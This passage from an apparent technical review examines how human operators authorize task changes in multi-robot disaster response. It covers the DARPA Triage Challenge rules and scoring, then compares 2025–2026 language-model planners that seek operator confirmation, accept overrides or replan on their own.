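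DARPA's ban on marking regions of interest could also rule out priority regions like the ones CSIRO's supervisor drew in the Subterranean Challenge, which are a useful way to steer a search. DARPA listed the ban under triage rather than navigation, so a region that only affected the robots' routes might have been acceptable, but a team would have needed a ruling from the judges to be sure.

Only the restart after a safety officer's emergency stop clearly required a person's approval. A safety officer could halt a robot immediately but could not restart it. The supervisor then decided whether the robot could safely continue, rather than comparing two tasks.

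### The time limit on human control

DARPA measured teleoperation by where people stood. The supervisor had to stay at least 4 feet (1.2 metres) from the base station's tables, and the drone pilots had to leave their controllers on a separate table. Whenever someone crossed the 4-foot line or touched the pilots' table, DARPA counted the time until that person moved away as teleoperation, with a minimum of one second each time.

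The clock therefore also counted the time a supervisor spent thinking at the keyboard. In a 30-minute run, a team could spend 12 minutes at the base station and still be 60% autonomous. That would be enough for eight changes of task at 90 seconds each, or 48 at 15 seconds each. A supervisor who read the screen from behind the line and stepped forward only to click could make many more.

In the Subterranean Challenge final, MARBLE's supervisor drove robots for 30% of the run, which is within the 40% allowance. But the supervisor also launched robots and reviewed reports at the base station, and DARPA's 2026 method would have counted all the time spent there. Because the two figures measure different things, a team that passed the 60% test did not necessarily need less help than MARBLE did.

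In the runs with medics, the score was

S = 100 × (0.20 L/N + 0.25 F + 0.25 R + 0.15 E + 0.15 B)

where L is the number of dying casualties whom medics treated in time and N is the number who would die during the run without treatment. F is the score for finding casualties quickly, R for rapid triage, E for ranking casualties correctly for evacuation, and B for choosing the right people for the first vehicles. Each of these runs from 0 to 1. A team that was autonomous for at least 60% of the time received 15 points on top.

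Suppose ten casualties would die without treatment. Each one the medics reach in time adds 2 points through the first term, so the autonomy bonus is worth as much as treating seven or eight of them. Treating someone may also improve the evacuation score a little. But a crew that had used up its 12 minutes would usually have lost points by taking over another robot, even if doing so saved a simulated life.

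Teams lost far fewer points by waiting for a person than by going over the limit. In a run with 20 casualties, a team lost about 0.2 points for finding and assessing one of them 90 seconds later. If a robot paused for 90 seconds and was late to six casualties as a result, the team would lose about 1.2 points. A team could therefore use a robot that occasionally asked before changing task without losing many points, provided the answers fitted into the 12 minutes. But teams had little reason to build one, since the robot could earn the same points by deciding for itself.

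### Lost links and drones that stay down

Drones commonly fly back to their launch point when they lose contact with the operator. Inside a building, the drone may hit a wall or a door frame on the way out. DARPA therefore told teams whose small drones entered buildings to program them to land where they were instead. A drone that had landed on the course could not take off again during that run.

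Landing is safer for people nearby, but it ends the drone's task, and the rest of its search goes unfinished unless another machine takes over. In the Subterranean Challenge, several teams had their ground robots drive back until the link returned and they could continue working. The 2026 section on lost communications covers only drones, so it sets no rule for ground robots that lose their link.

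The drone on the floor still counted towards the team's limit of ten active machines, so a team at the limit could not send in a replacement. Radio relays that ground robots dropped counted too, so each relay took the place of a robot or drone. Teams had to decide before the run how many of their ten places to use for relays.

When the crew signalled an emergency stop, a ground robot had to stop and wait until an operator took control. A drone flying outdoors had to hover or return to the launch area, and could land on the spot only if the operator told it to. Because these signals work only within radio range, a drone also needs its own rule for a lost link.

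### Which machine could take over

The rules also restricted which robot could replace another. DARPA set a minimum distance from casualties for each kind of robot, and allowed heavier drones indoors only if they had propeller guards.

| Machine | Minimum distance from a casualty | Allowed inside buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 2 m | Yes |
| Drone under 175 g | 1 m | Yes |
| Drone of 175–300 g | 2 m | Yes |
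| Drone of 300 g–5 kg | 6 m | With propeller guards |
| Drone over 5 kg | 10 m | With propeller guards |

In a hypothetical case, a ground robot breaks down on its way to a casualty in a room 5 metres across. The closest machine is a 1-kilogram drone with propeller guards. It is allowed to fly into the building but must stay 6 metres from the casualty, so it cannot enter the room. It might still be able to view the casualty down a long corridor. Otherwise, the team has to send a smaller drone or another ground robot, even if it is further away.

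Software that reassigns tasks by distance alone would make the wrong choice here, and an operator could approve it unless the screen showed each machine's distance limit. Breaking that limit triggered at least an emergency stop, and colliding with a casualty ended the whole run.

### Medics as part of the system

DARPA had tried combining robots and medics in 2025, in trials that DARPA (2025) described as demonstrations. Battelle, the research organization behind the DART team, reports that DARPA selected four systems to take part. It also reports that medics praised DART's technology, which Battelle developed. In 2026, the runs with medics decided the two largest prizes for the robot teams.

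The drones went in first, and the medics could enter ten minutes after the start. The casualties' condition did not change until then, when those with life-threatening injuries began to deteriorate. Each of these had a fixed time after which treatment came too late. DARPA classed people with severe bleeding as needing help within five minutes, and those with serious breathing problems within ten.

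The medics followed the robots' findings on smartphones. Each team designed its own display, which had to show at least where a casualty was, whether the case was urgent, and whether the problem was severe bleeding or difficulty breathing. Teams had an hour or more beforehand to show the medics how it worked.

In the AtomicOrchid trials, the planner had sent players specific assignments. The Triage Challenge required teams only to give the medics information about priorities, so a medic could choose a closer casualty over a more urgent one without refusing an order.

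Teams could also let their software use updates from the medics. A medic might mark a casualty as treated, and the software could then send the robot waiting there to search the next building. The medic would only have reported the treatment, because the robot's designers would have given permission for the change of task in advance. Similarly, in Hardin and Goodrich's simulated wilderness search, a supervisor redirected robots by confirming a backpack item.

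The clock for human control measured how long the crew was near its own equipment, so a medic's tap on a phone does not appear to have counted as teleoperation. Medics were a potentially valuable source of direction because they could see the casualties up close and the team would not lose autonomy time by using their reports. Designers would still have to prevent a busy medic's mistaken tap from sending a robot away from someone who needed it.

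A team's software could also request from DARPA's command post the locations of casualties who had died since the start. Teams no longer earned points for these casualties, so a planner could cancel any visits it had scheduled to them. In a real disaster nobody can provide such a list, so a robot or a medic would have to go and look.

Evacuation was another reason for the software to send robots back to casualties. Only 4 to 12 people, depending on the scenario, could leave in the first vehicles. A team could revise its priorities any number of times, and DARPA compared the last version with each person's condition in the final five minutes. Finding people quickly counted for more early in the run, and rechecking them mattered most near the end. Under a fixed rule to always search new ground first, robots would have missed some changes in casualties' condition.

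### RoboScout wins the finals

The University of Maryland's RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize, and DART came second. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three Spot robots. In the final scenario, as Violante describes it, a tornado had just hit an open-air market. Casualties were in collapsed buildings and basements, slumped in cars, lying in the open, or walking around asking for help.

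The University of Maryland's *Robots to the Rescue* explains that RoboScout's software combines observations from the drones and the robot dogs to assess each person's injuries. A second visit is therefore useful even after the first robot has sent a report, because a Spot on the ground may see an injury that a drone missed. The robots' tasks also depend on one another. If an operator redirects the Spot, the software may have to assess the casualty from the drone's view alone.

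DART had won both earlier events. The scores for those years come from DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*.

| Team | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 1st (92.5 points) | 1st (728) | Runner-up |
| RoboScout | 3rd (73.0) | 2nd (630) | Grand prize |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2nd (84.0) | 3rd (546) | No prize |
| UAS-DTU | 5th (40.5) | 5th (387) | First among self-funded teams at the gates |

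DARPA changed the scoring each year, so the totals do not measure progress from year to year. In 2025, the ranking depended on the course. DART scored 536 points to RoboScout's 383 at a simulated plane crash, but 192 to RoboScout's 247 on the night course.

DART also won three of the four gate prizes in 2026, for finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries. RoboScout won the fourth, for measuring heart and breathing rates. DART did better at most of the separate skills but lost the grand prize to RoboScout when teams had to combine them and work with medics. RoboScout may have coordinated its robots better or given the medics a more useful display. But a single championship run decided the grand prize, so one failed drone or a medic's wrong turn could have changed the result.

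DARPA describes the grand prize as an award for the most lives saved. Under the rules, treating casualties was worth only 20 of the 100 basic points, while finding people and triaging them rapidly was worth 50. A team with faster robots could win even if it treated fewer casualties.

DARPA's list of winners gives no scores for the finals and does not describe how the crews redirected their robots. It is unclear, therefore, whether RoboScout's operators intervened at a decisive moment or left the robots to choose their own tasks. The rules show only that operators could take over a robot and that the scoring discouraged them from doing so for long.

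### Autonomous response to wildfires

Another competition, the $11 million XPRIZE Wildfire, involved acting on a scene as well as assessing it. It had two tracks, one for detecting fires from space and one for autonomous wildfire response. XPRIZE (2026) announced the awards on 23 September.

The word "autonomous" does not specify who authorizes the response. An aircraft could leave its patrol on its own when it detects smoke but still need a person's approval to drop water. It could also have advance permission to do both, with an operator able to call it back. The difference matters because an aircraft that flies to a harmless campfire loses some time, but one that drops its water there may have none left for a dangerous fire.

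The rules of the 2010 MAGIC contest similarly required an operator to approve disarming a suspected bomb, but not sending a robot to it. A wildfire system could divide authority the same way, and approval would cause little delay if the operator checked the pictures while the aircraft was still on its way.

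## Language-model planners and operator confirmation, 2025–2026

Some planners that researchers built in 2025 and 2026 request the operator's approval before changing a robot's task, which robots in the DARPA competitions did not do. These planners use a language model, software trained on large amounts of text that can reply in words or computer code, to turn an operator's sentence into assignments for a team of robots.

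In one simulated test, requiring the operator's confirmation raised the share of successful missions from 62% to 94%. The researchers did not count how many bad plans the operators approved. Other designs change the robots' tasks immediately and leave the operator to object. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations and laboratories, and none from a disaster site.

### From a sentence to an assignment

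Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, describe a system for a team of drones that works in five steps:

1. One program transcribes the operator's speech, and another lists the objects in the drones' pictures.
2. The language model uses both to fill in a form with the type of task, its target, priority, constraints and area.
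3. It splits the task into parts and assigns them to drones, consulting stored notes on search tactics and on what each drone can do.
4. It writes the code that will fly the drones.
5. The operator approves or rejects the result.

An operator could also step in earlier, before the planner assigns tasks. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), the language model only translates instructions such as "make task X more urgent" into a structured command. It asks for clarification if the instruction is unclear and shows the operator its interpretation. Once the operator confirms the interpretation, a conventional planner works out the new assignments. The operator has then checked how the request was interpreted, but not which robot will drop its task as a result.

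Operators who check a plan in words can also miss errors in the code. Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) report in *UAV-SwarmAgent* that one model in their prototype changed the scale of the map coordinates without any notice in its output, which shifted every drone's route. A summary of that plan could have looked sensible. They moved route planning and dispatch into fixed software, and the system now shows the operator the planned points on a map before the drones leave.

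In 255 simulated missions run without operators, the later version found the incident, such as a burning house, 244 times. In five of the 11 failures, the model had placed no point near the incident. An operator might have noticed a house with no point on it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its detector missed it, so having an operator approve the route would not have helped.

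### Propose and confirm

In Ji and colleagues' system, the operator approves the plan before the robot acts. The operator sees a short summary of the plan and the code, and can open the model's reasoning. If the operator rejects the plan, the objection becomes a high-priority constraint and the model plans again.

Ji and colleagues describe the confirmation step as "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution". Confirmation ensures that the drones run the code the operator saw, with no further changes by the model. But the drones will still carry out any mistake in that code that the operator misses.

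Ten drone operators tested the system in a simulator, each using four methods in ten disaster scenes. One drone mapped obstacles, another looked for survivors and a third relayed radio signals. The mission ended in failure if a drone collided with something, broke a range limit or flew into a dangerous wind zone.

| Method | Successful missions | Survivors found | Average mission time |
|---|---|---|---|
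| Operator writes the code | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 s |
| Language model without the added knowledge and examples | 11% | 68.5% | 393 s |
| Full planner, no confirmation | 62% | 79.8% | 387 s |
| Full planner with confirmation | 94% | 94.8% | 463 s |

Operator confirmation added 76 seconds on average and prevented many failures, but 6% of missions still failed. Ji and colleagues do not explain why, so the results do not support the word "completely".

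The improvement came partly from catching the model's errors and partly from letting operators add information that the planner lacked, as ORCHID's editable allocations did. Without confirmation, 19% of all missions failed because of wind zones, which appeared at random places more than a minute into the mission, so nobody could have found them in the original plan. The researchers' example of useful feedback is an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the drones to avoid the northwest quadrant.

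When operators flagged a problem, the system successfully replanned in 97% of cases. This figure excludes bad plans that operators did not flag. If operators flagged 10 of 20 bad plans and the system fixed all 10, the figure would be 100%, even though the other 10 had gone ahead.

It is also unclear whether confirmation raises or lowers the operator's workload. In the results table, the workload score is 28.3 out of 100 with confirmation and 42.8 without it. In the text, the scores are reversed, and the rise from 28.3 to 42.8 is described as a small drawback of adding confirmation.

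### Do people catch bad plans?

The most direct measurement comes from an online study with no real robots. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected two plans from each version of the planner and earned a bonus for correct answers.

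Participants judged an average of 1.52 of the two plans correctly, or 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The score counts both accepting a wrong plan and rejecting a correct one as mistakes, so it does not show how often participants missed a wrong plan. They had no smoke, radio traffic or other robots to distract them, but they were not trained operators.

Explanations raised the average to 1.76, a statistically significant improvement. The explanations included whether the plan worked and, if not, what was wrong with it. A planner that has not detected an error in its plan cannot provide this information. Even with this information, participants misjudged about one plan in eight.

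Another version let participants choose a step from which the model would rewrite the plan. Their accuracy was 1.38, slightly lower than without this option, though the difference could be due to chance. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may have checked the revised plan less carefully because they assumed the model had corrected itself. This is a concern for any system that replans after an objection, because the operator must then judge a second plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of language-model assistants for everyday tasks, also found that some users missed errors in plans they were supposed to fix.

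*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to rescue work, a simulated chemical-plant emergency. Removing human verification from the planner lowered the plan-quality score from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of completed tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. It also cut planning time from 15.2 to 2.5 seconds. The test does not show how many errors people overlooked when verifying plans.

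Planning and approval together can also take much longer than 15 seconds. In a small pilot reported in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), people reviewed and approved all 14 plans for taking apart electric-car batteries. The robots' first action came an average of 198 seconds after the request, including the software's planning time. That delay may be acceptable in a workshop, but it is almost half the length of an average robot run at the World Trade Center.

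### CoMuRoS changes the plan without asking

*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) presents CoMuRoS, a system that lets the operator override task changes. A central language model assigns the tasks, and each robot's own model writes code using a list of functions the robot can perform. When a robot reports an event that matters to the team, the central model makes a new plan and the robots carry it out. The operator sees the event and the new plan in a chat window and can interrupt at any time.

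In the simulated disaster case, the operator asks a drone and a four-legged robot to find all survivors and bring them first-aid kits. The central model assigns the search to the drone and the deliveries to the four-legged robot. When the drone detects and reports a survivor, the central model sends the survivor's coordinates to the four-legged robot, while the drone keeps searching.

This is barely a task reallocation, because the walking robot already had the delivery task and only needed a destination. Borate and colleagues report no success rate for this case.

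In a laboratory experiment, a central model changed a robot's task partway through. A walking robot was carrying an object while a wheeled robot with an arm drove towards a bottle. Someone knocked the object to the floor, and a third robot reported it. The central model reassigned the wheeled robot to retrieve the object and told the walking robot to sit so that the arm could reach its back. The wheeled robot replaced the object, the walking robot finished the delivery, and the wheeled robot resumed its drive to the bottle.

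This worked in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the new plan's steps were in the wrong order, and an operator would have had to notice the mistake while the robots were already acting.

The operator's ability to override the robots also depends on them reporting the right events. In another trial, a robot detected someone throwing a red object in front of it, correctly classified this as irrelevant and did not report it. Such filtering spares the operator pointless messages, but if a robot filtered out a faint voice, the operator would not know there was a decision to override.

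### Corrections that survive a new plan

A language-model planner may repeat a mistake in its next plan even after an operator corrects it. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structured Authority Injection* that the model may misread a correction typed in ordinary language, and that the correction may lose influence as newer messages are added.

Their method, published in October 2026, turns corrections into three types of rule:

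| Type | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Robot 2's battery is critical, so give it no more jobs | Until the operator cancels it or the job concerned is finished |
| Priority | Job 6 is a cardiac arrest, so give it priority 5 | Until the operator cancels it or the job is finished |
| Strategy | Keep the robots in separate areas | For a set number of planning rounds, or the whole mission |

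The operator enters each rule through a form. A server rejects the rule if, for example, the robot's number is missing. The server puts all active rules at the top of the instructions the model receives each time it plans. Constraints rank above priorities, which rank above strategies. A newer rule replaces an older one of the same type for the same robot or task. The model can read the rules but cannot change or delete them.

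An override effectively becomes a standing limit on what the planner may later do without operator confirmation. The server ensures that the model receives this rule but doesn't enforce it. CSIRO's rule that manual assignments take priority is stronger in this respect, because the software that compares the bids enforces it.

Software can also enforce safety limits on drones controlled by language models. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server between the model and the drone that checks every command. In 110 simulated trials that tested the boundary of the permitted flying area, no drone left it. Software can check a boundary easily, but an instruction such as "spread out" is much harder to check.

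Tran and colleagues tested their rules with nine language models in eight simulated scenarios, running each combination five times. For the same model, the share of completed tasks was higher with a rule than without one in 18 of the 71 usable comparisons, lower in 13 and the same in 40. The researchers excluded one more comparison because the model used up its output limit before assigning any tasks, which would have left the robots without orders on a real mission.

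The scenario most relevant to a rescue added an urgent search task after the robots had started work. With a priority rule, six of the nine models did better, one showed no change, and two did much worse, one of them falling from 80% of tasks completed to none. When one task was in a sealed room that no robot could reach, a constraint helped four models and harmed none. Model size did not predict whether the rules would help, so a rescue team would have to test its own model beforehand.

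The experiment does not show that typed rules work better than ordinary sentences, because the models in the comparison runs received no correction at all. The researchers also entered each rule before the first round of planning, so they did not test whether an operator could correct a mistake halfway through a mission.

### HECTOR's operator and the cost of asking

*HECTOR*, from April 2026, takes new missions by voice, text or template, but search and optimization software makes the assignments. During a mission, the operator can directly add or cancel tasks, change their priorities or deadlines, and reassign robots. The software also replans by itself when robots finish tasks or a team reports that it cannot continue.

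In a simulation with 80 robots, HECTOR replanned 12 times in about three minutes. Calculating each new plan took 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 seconds at most. With 170 robots and 100 tasks, the longest calculation took 1.65 seconds.

The new plans went to the robots without waiting for approval. At 15 seconds each, approving all 12 plans would have taken an operator the entire three minutes. When plans change this often, a person can realistically approve only selected changes.

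HECTOR did pause for a decision when the operator's own commands conflicted. The operator had raised the priority of one task and assigned ten robots to another, which left too few for the first. The software flagged the conflict and prompted the operator to choose which command to follow, and the operator chose the urgent task. This kind of prompt is worth the operator's time because only the operator knows which command matters more.

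When it replans, HECTOR does not interrupt tasks already under way. At one point, the operator raised the priority of a task that a busy team was due to do next. The team finished its current task, and the planner formed another team for the urgent one, which it can do only if suitable robots are free.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues at the same university ran a trial of their system with eight real robots in a 16-by-14-metre model of an industrial plant. A robot fighting a fire detected an injured person, but its group could not carry out a rescue, so the software gave the job to another group that was also fighting a fire. That group finished its firefighting task before starting the rescue, 70 seconds after the first robot had detected the casualty. The mission's rules ranked rescues above fires, but the software applied that ranking only to tasks that had not started.

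A planner that needs few approvals can still keep its operator very busy. The three operators in this trial each intervened 16 times in ten minutes on average. In a larger simulation with 40 robots, one operator made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, about one every five seconds. Many of these inputs identified or checked objects the robots had found.

### When the link fails

None of the four main designs has a tested procedure for a robot that loses contact for several minutes.

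| System | Who authorizes a new plan | Where researchers tested it | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' drone framework | The operator, before action | Simulation | Exceeding the radio range limit ends the mission in failure |
| CoMuRoS | The software, and the operator can override it | Simulation and laboratory | The designers give no procedure |
| Structured Authority Injection | The software, under the operator's rules | Simulation | The tests included no communication delays |
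| *HECTOR* | The software, and the operator can give direct commands | Simulation | Separated robots cannot coordinate until contact returns |

In Ji and colleagues' design, a drone that found a survivor while out of contact could not get a new plan approved. A CoMuRoS robot that found a survivor while out of contact could not report it to the central model, so the rest of the team would keep following the old plan.

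Structured Authority Injection might help after contact returns. The planner keeps the operator's rules, so the next plan would take them into account and the operator would not have to repeat them.

The HECTOR tests included delays of only 10 to 100 milliseconds. These delays lengthened one task from 31.0 to 41.2 seconds and changed which robots worked together. If such brief delays can alter assignments, an operator cannot assume that a robot is still doing the task assigned in the last plan they saw.

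Ramos Silva and Burke tested a longer interruption. Their server stores the progress of a mission, so a simulated drone completed a 37.8-minute flight even though the program commanding it was disconnected for four minutes. That program followed a fixed script, and when language models supervised the same mission instead, six of nine trials failed.

One cause of failures in the researchers' tests was that the models acted on server status messages that seemed to describe the whole mission but covered only one leg. The researchers concluded that the component that tracks the mission should also report its status. An operator who reconnects after four minutes needs that report to be accurate, because approving a robot's next task makes sense only if the last one is finished.
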